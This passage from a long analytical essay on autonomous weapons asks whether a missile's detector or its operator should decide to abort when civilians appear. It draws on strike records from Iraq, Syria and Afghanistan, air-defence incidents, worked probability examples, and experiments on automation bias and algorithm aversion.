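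Larry Lewis makes a similar argument from military experience in a report for CNA (2018). He thought diplomats were paying too much attention to the moment when someone pulls the trigger. Forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties after 2009 partly by leaving soldiers fewer decisions to make under pressure. Planners studied daily life in an area so that troops would not mistake normal activity for enemy activity, and they placed snipers in advance so that troops would be less likely to need artillery or bombs.

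He also applies the idea to friendly fire. On 2 April 2003 two US Navy jets were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft had reported them as friendly, but a Patriot air-defence missile battery listed them as unknown. Its software then misclassified the lead jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the launchers to their operating mode without checking the track. Seconds later the system fired automatically, destroying the jet and killing its pilot.

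Lewis lists earlier decisions that could have changed the outcome, including where to put the battery, whether to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and how to align the battery's data with the early-warning aircraft's. The information that should have stopped the attack already existed, and better preparation could have given it to the operator or the battery's software.

But Lewis wants earlier decisions to supplement later ones, in what he calls a "safety net". His recommended practices include checking for previously unnoticed civilians, which people or sensors have to do shortly before the attack. He admits that the changes in Afghanistan did not eliminate mistakes. His proposal therefore supports writing a rule for the child in advance, but not launching a missile that ignores what its camera detects.

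### The American directive

The United States already has a general rule for weapons whose attacks depart from the plan. Under the January 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive, tests must show that a weapon completes its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or "obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

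Whether the missile should strike depends on what the commander intended. If the order says only "command posts in this district, before noon", a missile that hits a house with a child in the doorway has stayed within its limits. If the order also rules out attacks when someone new comes into view, the missile must turn away or request instructions from its operator. If the enemy is jamming the link, it can only turn away. The software can compare its data only with limits that somebody has loaded, so a commander's intention to obey the law does not restrict the missile unless it has been loaded as a limit.

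The directive may have changed since its January 2023 revision, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed as the latest in March. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update it, until 3 September. Just Security still described the update as "pending" on 24 July. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon met the deadline and whether a new version keeps the rule about ending an attack. The memorandum also ordered annual reviews, which according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

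The memorandum gives mixed support to deciding before launch. It requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their behaviour towards given objectives, and a good directive could achieve that. It also requires them to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A missile that nobody can communicate with after launch meets this requirement only if corrective action can include changes to later missiles.

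Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, told Breaking Defense he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried update might shorten testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. He also said an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident so that an ally would restrict American forces on its territory. Fixed rules make this easier, because an enemy who learns which conditions make a weapon continue its attack can try to stage them. Outsiders have little evidence of how the directive works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the policy.

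### A rule for the house

A commander might write the following rule for the attack on the house. The rule and its figures are invented.

1. If the camera detects a person near the house who was not in view when the software selected it, the missile aborts.
2. If more than eight seconds remain, the missile first sends the picture to the operator and stays on course. If it has received no answer by the time two seconds remain, it aborts.
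3. The missile continues only if the operator answers that the figure is not a person, or if the patrol exception applies. For the exception to apply, the commander must have switched it on before launch, and a friendly patrol must have reported fire from this house within the past two minutes.
4. The missile obeys any order from the operator to stop.

The eight seconds cover the same video and command delays as before, three seconds for the operator to look and answer, and two seconds for the missile to turn 40 metres off course.

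When the child appears at the door, only six seconds remain, so under the rule the missile turns away at once and ends up 360 metres to one side. It would also turn away from a large dog that the software mistook for a child. The commander accepted that risk by signing. If the dog appeared with twelve seconds left, the operator would have time to look at the picture and let the attack continue.

The number of aborts depends on when the commander attacks. Suppose people come into view at random, on average once a minute by day and once every twenty minutes at night. The chance of somebody appearing in the last eight seconds is then 1 − e^(−8/60), or about one in eight, by day and 1 − e^(−8/1200), or about one in 150, at night. Attacking at night, as Wood's advice about farmers might suggest, would therefore lead to fewer aborts. That would not mean fewer civilians were in the house, because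 a family asleep under the roof never comes into view.

Suppose a friendly patrol under fire from the house has called for the missile, and the commander has switched on the exception. While the missile is in the air, the soldiers storm the house instead of waiting. Four seconds before impact, two of them appear in the doorway. The software detects two new people, but the patrol's last report is only ninety seconds old, so the exception applies and the missile continues. Even if the operator recognises the soldiers within a second of seeing them, the order to stop arrives only at the moment of impact. The missile kills the soldiers, although the software followed the rule exactly.

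A planner who had thought of this could have had the patrol send a signal to cancel the exception before going in. But the patrol might forget to send it, or the enemy might jam it.

### Facts that nobody listed

The main objection to deciding in advance is that nobody can list every fact that will matter. Devitt takes this objection seriously, quoting the Prussian general Moltke, who wrote that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. The advance care directives she uses as a medical model give further support to the objection. Research has often failed to link them to better outcomes, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and decisions near the end of life are rarely simple.

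She replies that autonomous systems are not patients and that people can limit what these systems do. It may be possible to plan acceptably for a small set of functions, and a machine will not later depart from its directive. This reliability is useful when the directive is right, but it is the problem when the directive is wrong, as with the patrol. A pilot who recognised friendly soldiers in the doorway would break off the attack whatever the order said.

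The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise a version of the objection, arguing that autonomous weapons cannot adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood replies that international law does not require weapons to do this. A grenade cannot change course either, so a soldier must decide beforehand whether to throw one into a building. If a weapon is not suited to the conditions in a place, people should not send it there.

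The grenade is a fair comparison for a weapon that lands within seconds, but the facts have much longer to change when a missile searches a district for an hour. Wood agrees that precautions must increase with distance and time. Unlike a grenade, the missile also has a camera. Even if the law does not require a weapon to respond to new information, a commander whose missile can detect the child needs a good reason not to let it turn away.

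Lewis would first use autonomous weapons in easier places, such as under water, where they rarely encounter civilians, and move to harder ones as militaries learn from experience. His CNA report also describes a self-driving bus that had an accident on its first day on the road in 2017. The bus stopped correctly behind a taxi, and the taxi reversed into it. The software had rules for driving properly but none for dealing with other people's bad driving. Lewis concludes that weapons need extra safeguards against accidents, as well as rules that keep them within the law.

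A rule with a suitable default can also cover facts that nobody listed. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million combinations, too many for any team to write an instruction for each. "Abort unless the scene matches what the commander approved" covers them all, as long as the sensors detect the difference. They don't detect the children in the cellar, and in a busy street the missile might abort almost every time. Designers are then tempted to add exceptions, but each one creates a new way for the missile to continue when it shouldn't, and the patrol's soldiers died because of one.

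### The field near Bakhmut

In a reported attack in Ukraine, permission given in advance left no chance to reconsider after launch. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, about two years earlier ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI identified the targets, and described the method as "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

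If that description is accurate, people chose the area and the time, and their permission covered whatever the drones found there. If the cameras had recorded a wounded soldier, a man with his hands up or a lost Ukrainian scout, nothing in the plan as Kokhanovskyy describes it would have made the drones stop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not report that any such person was there, and a manufacturer may exaggerate what his product does.

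Wood could still count this as human control. One of his examples is a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and sends a weapon that can do it. But "everything" is a far looser instruction than "every armoured vehicle", and deciding in advance protects people only if the decision includes reasons to stop. A directive like Devitt's would have required somebody to write down and sign what the drones should do about a man with his hands up.

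It would also require a record of the mission, which the weapon would transmit once communications resumed. This works for a patrol vessel that returns, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys its record unless it has already transmitted it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when drones fly without a link because of jamming, people cannot verify what they detected or targeted, even afterwards. A commander then cannot learn which facts the rule left out, so the next rule may be no better.

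In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew with no link to anyone. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. An instruction to abort when someone came into view might not have helped, because the drone did not reach its target and its camera may never have had the people in view. The decision that could have saved them was whether to send an experimental drone to blow up fuel tanks where civilians were sheltering.

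## Which of the two is more often right about civilians

Anyone who decides whether the weapon or its operator should prevail is relying on some estimate of how often each is wrong about civilians. That estimate can draw on thousands of pages of records about people, but only a few well-documented incidents involving autonomous weapons.

### Mistakes in Iraq and Syria

When someone reports that an American air strike has harmed civilians, the US military assesses the report. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) analyses more than 1,300 of these assessments, covering strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan, a journalist, obtained them by suing the Department of Defense. The military judged more than 200 of the reports credible, meaning it thought civilian casualties were more likely than not, and rejected about 1,100. The New York Times also sent reporters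 to the sites of 60 incidents that the military had judged credible and about three dozen others.

Hathaway and Khan give percentages for each cause, mostly from the newspaper's analysis, but no raw counts. An incident can have more than one cause.

| Cause | Incidents the military accepted | Sites the newspaper visited |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of incidents | 17% of incidents |
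| Attackers failed to detect civilians | About 20% of incidents | 37% of accepted incidents, nearly 75% of casualties |
| The strike set off other explosives | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Civilians arrived after the weapon's release | More than half of incidents, 10% of casualties | – |

More than half of the accepted incidents involved someone who came into view between release and impact, like the child at the door, but these incidents produced only a tenth of the casualties. At the sites that reporters visited, most of the dead and injured were people the attackers had never detected.

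The difference probably stems partly from how the military checks reports. Its assessors relied heavily on video of the strike, which can show a man walking into the frame but not a family under a roof. The gap is similar for children, whom the military acknowledged killing or injuring in 27 per cent of the accepted incidents, compared with 62 per cent in the sample that reporters examined on the ground. The military's files therefore overrepresent the mistakes that a camera can detect, and a planner who relied on them alone would expect too much from the missile's camera.

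### What a better sensor could have changed

A camera on the weapon would help most when someone appears shortly before impact. In February 2017, a strike on a vehicle killed a man walking along the same road. Another strike that month targeted a man at a funeral in Mosul and killed two civilians. Both aircraft watching the target had zoomed in on him, and the assessment recommended an extra aircraft to watch a wider area. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a CNA report (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), says that drone operators often zoom in just before an attack, and that crews in Afghanistan learned to widen the view instead. A wider view helps before release, while a camera on the missile can still detect someone in the last few seconds.

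A sharper image might also have prevented some misidentifications. In Ramadi in November 2015, the attackers saw somebody dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. A later review concluded that the object was a person about the size of a child.

In other cases the attackers could see well enough but drew the wrong conclusion. Before a strike on two homes in Mosul in September 2015, they watched up to seven men outside a villa, some opening and closing a gate for arriving cars. They took the villa for a guarded enemy headquarters. Nobody was carrying a weapon, but the attackers discounted that because Islamic State fighters often hid theirs. The strike killed four civilians. According to the military's review, more video might have shown women and ordinary domestic life, so watching for longer could have helped more than a better lens. Software trained on what those analysts considered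 suspicious would probably have made the same mistake.

Better cameras would have helped people indoors least. In March 2017 the military struck two supposed headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, and killed ten civilians. The intelligence on one of them was a single report nearly six months old, and the military had recorded only about a minute of video of the site before and after the strike. A missile's camera would have added only a few seconds of footage of the roof. In November 2016 another strike destroyed a house to kill two fighters who had tried to enter the compound. Eight members of a family were hiding inside, including a week-old baby. The coalition and its partners had told residents to shelter at home, which should have made the attackers doubt a quick scan of an empty street.

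Secondary explosions are even harder to foresee. In March 2017, in the al-Jadida district of Mosul, a bomb aimed at two snipers on a roof set off explosives inside the building. The building collapsed, killing 101 civilians sheltering in the lower floors and four more next door. The military did not know about the civilians or the explosives. An onboard camera would have correctly shown the two snipers, but not what was inside the building.

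Lewis and Ilachinski classify about 2,000 incidents from several wars in a similar way. They separate misidentification, in which attackers mistake civilians for a military target and aim at them, from collateral damage, in which an attack on a real military target also harms civilians. Some misidentifications are misperceptions, as with the men at the gate. Others are misassociations, in which correct information about an enemy is attached to the wrong person or vehicle. Most of the collateral damage was unexpected, either because the attackers did not know that civilians were there or because the weapon missed or had effects that nobody had predicted.

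According to CNA's 2018 report, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan, far more than the 4 per cent of incidents in the Iraq and Syria files. The wars were different, and the Afghan cases include soldiers on the ground who fired in what they thought was self-defence. But the share was 17 per cent at the sites in Iraq and Syria that reporters visited, which suggests the military often failed to recognise that it had aimed at the wrong people.

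Sometimes a person detects civilians, but the warning doesn't reach those deciding whether to attack. In February 2010, analysts watching drone video of vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, told the drone's crew that children were present. The troops responsible for the decision never heard this. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots, who were nearest the target, stopped firing only when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear.

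### When soldiers hit their own side

People also misidentify their own forces. CNA counted 109 American casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003, of which 19, or 17 per cent, were from friendly fire.

Near Basra that March, two American pilots saw something orange on a line of vehicles and wondered whether it was the panels that friendly forces use to identify themselves. They asked their controller, who could not see the vehicles and mistakenly told them that no friendly forces were near. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. They had the decisive evidence but discounted it because of the controller's report.

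CNA considers friendly fire easier to reduce than civilian harm because friendly forces can share their positions and carry identification equipment. A better sensor could have prevented some of these attacks if the vehicles had carried a signal for it to detect, but civilians generally carry no such signal.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

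All of his sources agreed, so he had no obvious reason to stop. But agreement is strong evidence only if the sources could have been wrong independently. If the intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy in that place, three reports might have been little better evidence than one. Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine decide in close ground combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

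His story is good evidence for giving a platoon leader another source of information, but weaker evidence against letting a machine decide, because a person made the mistake he describes. His case against letting a machine decide depends on his argument that software calculates probabilities and cannot judge what people intend.

### The airliner and the Navy jet

Two air-defence incidents offer a more direct comparison, because investigators could set what the machine recorded against what its crew did.

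In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The recollections below come from different crew members.

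| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles (missile launch) | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily, but one crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending. Three others supported him, though investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He said he had reacted to colleagues he knew to be reliable. The captain's large displays could not show altitude in real time.

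A Navy medical team suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the error. People convinced that an attack is under way may reject information that does not fit. Officials also first told the public that the aircraft was diving, but the investigation found that it was climbing (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from the ship's combat system. The senior officers who reviewed it disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it would have settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack the ship.

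A correct altitude reading also did not show whether the aircraft was civilian. Crowe pointed out that the system was not designed to identify the type of aircraft. One of the ship's instruments contributed to the error by displaying a military identification code that the crew associated with F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft, because an operator had left the instrument set to the area around the airfield. The airliner's code was in the system, but Crowe argued that an attacker could use such a code as camouflage. Software that prevented firing on any aircraft sending that code would have spared the airliner, but an enemy could have exploited the same rule.

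Other people judged the aircraft correctly. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, considered it no threat, partly because of its course and the absence of military radar signals. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. On the *Vincennes*, one officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the ship's captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

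The opposite happened when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in Iraq in April 2003. The software mistook the jet for a missile, and the operator did not check. Automation bias may help explain why. According to CNA, the software had also calculated that the supposed missile would land inside the area the battery was defending, at a time when commanders feared chemical attacks. Less than two weeks earlier, another Patriot battery had mistaken a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

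A rule that the machine decides might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Navy pilot. A rule that the person decides would have saved the pilot only if the operator had checked something besides the software's classification. Information was available to check in both cases, since the airliner's altitude was on a readout within reach and an early-warning aircraft had already reported the pilot's jet as friendly.

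### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may be weaker evidence than it looks that machines are worse than people at avoiding civilians, because the drone's operators chose at least the site. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that they sent it to a particular petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, the operators chose the tanks too.

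The evidence that nobody was steering the drone comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They found no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was sending radio signals. The onboard computer was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its terrain images and target-recognition code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, notes that the report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia, which made the computers, confirmed what they were. This is fairly strong evidence that Russia was testing drones that steer themselves, but the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials for the details of the one that killed the three.

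Even if those details are right, they don't show that software mistook a civilian for a soldier. The recognition software may have worked as intended, and the drone crashed into a wall on the way to its target. Neither Kramer nor Meduza describes the drone as having any means of detecting bystanders. People had chosen a city petrol station as the target, and local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects during its tests. A careful operator watching live video might have aborted the attack, but an operator willing to attack that station might have continued.

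Kramer also reports that some experts favor the opposite policy, requiring future weapons to carry AI, because bombs and shells do not detect what they are about to hit. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had a camera and a computer, but they did not protect the people nearby. Such a rule would have to require software that detects bystanders and a weapon that can turn away from them.

### How much to trust an alarm

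Incidents like these cannot show which party is more often right, because most records are made only after something goes wrong. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew were in no hurry, so they moved to look from another angle, saw that the two were children and held their fire. Because no one was hurt, a file of civilian casualties would not include this case.

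A fair comparison of the missile and its operator would measure, in the same kinds of place, how often each misses civilians who are present and how often each reports civilians who are not there. CNA recommended in 2018 that states compare how often autonomous weapons and other weapons attack the wrong people. A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because it does not separate misses from false alarms. Lewis and Ilachinski cite Chinese software with a reported accuracy of 92 per cent at identifying American military aircraft on runways. A parked aircraft is large and has a distinctive outline, so it is probably easier to identify than a child half hidden by a door.

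A detector can find most groups of civilians even if most of its alarms are false, so the two rates need to be separated. Suppose, as an invented example, that civilians are present in 50 of 1,000 planned strikes. The weapon's detector raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those 50, which is 45 true alarms, and in 10 per cent of the other 950, which is 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, are true, because strikes without civilians are so much more common that even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

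Now suppose the operator looks and sees nobody, which happens in 60 per cent of strikes where civilians are present and 95 per cent of strikes where they are absent. Assume too that the operator's errors are independent of the detector's. The 1,000 strikes then divide as follows.

| Detector | Operator | Civilians present | No civilians | Chance of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Sees somebody | 18 | 4.75 | 79% |
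| Alarm | Sees nobody | 27 | 90.25 | 23% |
| No alarm | Sees somebody | 2 | 42.75 | 4% |
| No alarm | Sees nobody | 3 | 812.25 | 0.4% |

When the detector raises an alarm and the operator sees nobody, the chance that civilians are there is 27 ÷ (27 + 90.25), or 23 per cent. The operator is probably right, but aborting may still be better. If H is the harm of striking the civilians and C is the harm of aborting, continuing has an expected harm of 0.23 × H, so aborting is better whenever C is less than that.

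If the strike would kill one child, aborting is better only if it would lead to fewer than 0.23 expected deaths. Aborting an attack on a house that the army can attack again tomorrow would probably lead to fewer. Aborting an attack that a trapped patrol needs might lead to one expected death, as in the earlier example, and continuing would then look better. If the alarm in that case concerned a family of five, continuing would lead to 1.15 expected deaths, and aborting would look better again.

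With these figures, the operator is right about whether civilians are present in about 922 of the 1,000 strikes and the detector in 900. When they disagree, the operator is right in 92 cases and the detector in 70. But the operator misses civilians in 30 strikes and the detector in only five. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would be right 950 times, more often than either of them, even though it would miss civilians every time they were present. Being right more often is therefore a poor reason to give either of them the decision.

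Comparing what happens under each rule is more useful. If only the operator can stop a strike, 30 strikes hit civilians and the army aborts about 68. If either party can stop it, 3 strikes hit civilians and the army aborts about 185. The second rule prevents 27 strikes on civilians but adds about 117 aborts, a little over four for each strike prevented. Whether that is justified depends on the consequences of an abort, which could be a few minutes' delay or the deaths of a patrol.

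The chance that an alarm is right also depends on where the weapon is used. If civilians are present in 200 of 1,000 strikes, as they might be in a busy town, that chance rises from 23 per cent to 59. It falls to about 3 per cent if they are present in only five, as might happen far out at sea. An engineer who tested the detector only at sea could measure its error rates correctly and still give operators in a town bad advice about how seriously to take an alarm.

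It also matters what the operator means by seeing nobody. An operator who was watching the vehicles in the yard has told us nothing about the door, so the chance that the figure there is a child stays at 32 per cent. An operator who looked at the figure and recognised a dog has told us much more. Suppose such an operator would mistake a child for a dog 5 per cent of the time and correctly report a dog in 90 per cent of the false alarms. The chance of a child then falls to about 3 per cent. The weapon's software could take account of this if the operator's screen had separate buttons for "I see no one" and "I see it, and it's a dog".

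The assumption that the two parties' errors are independent is doubtful when both rely on the same camera. If they tend to miss the same children, the children who trigger an alarm will mostly be easy to see, so an operator who looks and sees nobody should be more reassuring than the calculation implies. If the same shadows and bin bags tend to fool both parties, an operator who sees nobody is less reassuring than it implies. Tests would have to record both parties' errors on each strike to show which effect is larger.

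This calculation offers only two choices, but the law also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target. If a drone can circle and look again, its operator can't skip the second look just because the first one gave an acceptable percentage. The law also provides no common unit for C and H, so two reasonable commanders may disagree about whether the same expected harm is proportionate.

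With a large enough C, the sum would also justify aiming at a person whom everyone knew to be a civilian, which the principle of distinction forbids whatever the army stands to gain. How the law treats an attacker who makes an honest mistake about the facts is a separate question from the odds. In the case of the child at the door, six seconds before impact, there may be time only to abort or continue, but the operator of a circling drone with the same 23 per cent chance has time to look again, and the law requires them to do so.

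## What people do when a machine disagrees with them

The calculation about 1,000 strikes was based on the detector and the operator producing separate judgements. These stop being separate once the operator sees the alarm. If operators always adopt the detector's answer, or always dismiss its alarms, the army has only one judgement, the detector's in the first case and the operator's in the second.

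Automation bias would lead the operator to approve whatever the machine recommends. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. Which tendency endangers civilians depends on what the machine reports.

| The machine reports | It is wrong, and the operator accepts it | It is right, and the operator dismisses it |
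|---|---|---|
| An enemy | The attack hits civilians | An enemy escapes |
| Civilians | The army calls off an attack it could have made | The attack hits civilians |

An operator who ignores the image of the child makes the error in the bottom right-hand corner. None of the experiments below measured that error separately, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

### A robot that answered at random

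In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to act as drone operators in a simulation. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, and each photograph was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

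When a robot disagreed with them, 135 students in a laboratory changed their answers 58 per cent of the time, and 423 Americans taking part online changed theirs 67 per cent of the time. The students' accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent, and the online group's fell from 65 per cent to 41 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Giving the robot a human face and gestures made little difference. The online participants changed their answers 68 per cent of the time when the humanoid disagreed, and 65 per cent when a plain machine with a text display did.

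In both groups, people were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, so the robot dissuaded them from strikes more easily than it persuaded them to strike. This happened even though the instructions had warned that letting enemies go would also lead to civilian deaths. The result is encouraging for an alert about a child, because such an alert is a reason not to strike. But it also means that a false alarm over a dog could stop an attack that a trapped patrol needs.

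The experiment mainly measured whether people yielded to a machine that was wrong, in either direction. Participants could not check the symbol again, which made yielding tempting. Those who yielded had also been less sure of their first answer than those who did not (among the students, 49 versus 66 on a 100-point scale). An operator who can replay the video is better placed than the participants were, but one with a frozen image on a jammed link is in much the same position. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant training.

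### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a different visual task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge, from the shape of the wings and tail of a partly hidden aircraft, whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Even in five practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, little better than guessing. In the harder test rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by eye.

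They changed it 23 per cent of the time. This figure can't be compared with the 58 per cent in the robot experiment, because it includes cases in which the adviser agreed with them, and some of the changes were corrections. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may make people trust it more than they would with none.

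In May 2025 a follow-up gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

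Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This result is weaker than it looks. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it must include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Because the study counts people as following advice only if they switched, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer appears to count as having rejected it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The result does not show that officers would ignore nearly half of all correct warnings.

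The finding about wrong advice is better supported, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference, because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy and volunteered in 2025, while the comparison group came from nine countries in 2022. The task also included no civilians. A "friendly" aircraft belonged to the participant's own armed forces, so the results apply most directly to friendly fire.

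### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that militaries use in targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The team found no automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

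This study is the best evidence so far on military personnel, but it concerns prompts to fire. Distrust of the software meant fewer approved strikes, which would protect civilians if the software had picked the wrong target. The study compared two sources of intelligence, so it shows which one participants trusted more, but not whether they were right to. It also doesn't show how they would respond to software prompts to hold fire, which they might follow even if they distrust prompts to fire.

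In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put 81 Australian officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip of about 20 seconds, somebody appeared carrying either a weapon or a harmless phone or camera. Some clips had accurate labels like those recognition software produces, some had inaccurate labels and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly, even in a second group who saw darkened and blurred footage. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI once they had seen it make a mistake.

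The cadets ignored the labels, but they did not see well without them. The study's estimates imply that when a person in military clothing held an unusually shaped camera and the label was inaccurate, the cadets fired about 68 per cent of the time in the clear footage and 80 per cent in the blurred footage. An accurate label might have saved that person. But the published model gives one average effect for labels on weapons and harmless objects, so it cannot show whether warnings not to fire had a different effect from prompts to fire. The blurred round also had only 27 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude only that researchers should stop assuming soldiers will always give weight to what AI tells them.

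People may also trust a machine to recognise things but not to make moral judgements about them. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, compared robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in a military setting. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No one in the robot group mentioned following the robot's advice blindly, although people do not always notice what has influenced them. Operators may be less likely to resist an alert that only reports a child at the door than one that recommends calling off the attack, because the first leaves the decision to them.

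### Whether control is only nominal

In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Schwarz argues that operators may have the power to intervene but be unable to use it as moral agents. People can deliberate slowly or react automatically, and with computers they mostly react automatically. When they do, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. Operators also cannot see how the software reached its answer, or what was never turned into data for it. Armies want these weapons for their speed, so operators have less and less time to object.

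The newer experiments are evidence against the idea that people nearly always take the machine's answer. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice only 8 per cent of the time, and the Israeli personnel preferred human officers. But a gunner who dismisses every label after one mistake is also using a quick rule to save effort instead of thinking about the case at hand, and the rule leaves the gunner no better informed.

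These experiments do not weaken Schwarz's argument about time. The aircraft task allowed at least seven seconds for the first answer, the Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds, and the drone simulation had no time limit. In the attack on the house, the operator has two or three seconds to recognise the child and act. None of the experiments shows how trained people respond to a contradictory alert in so little time.

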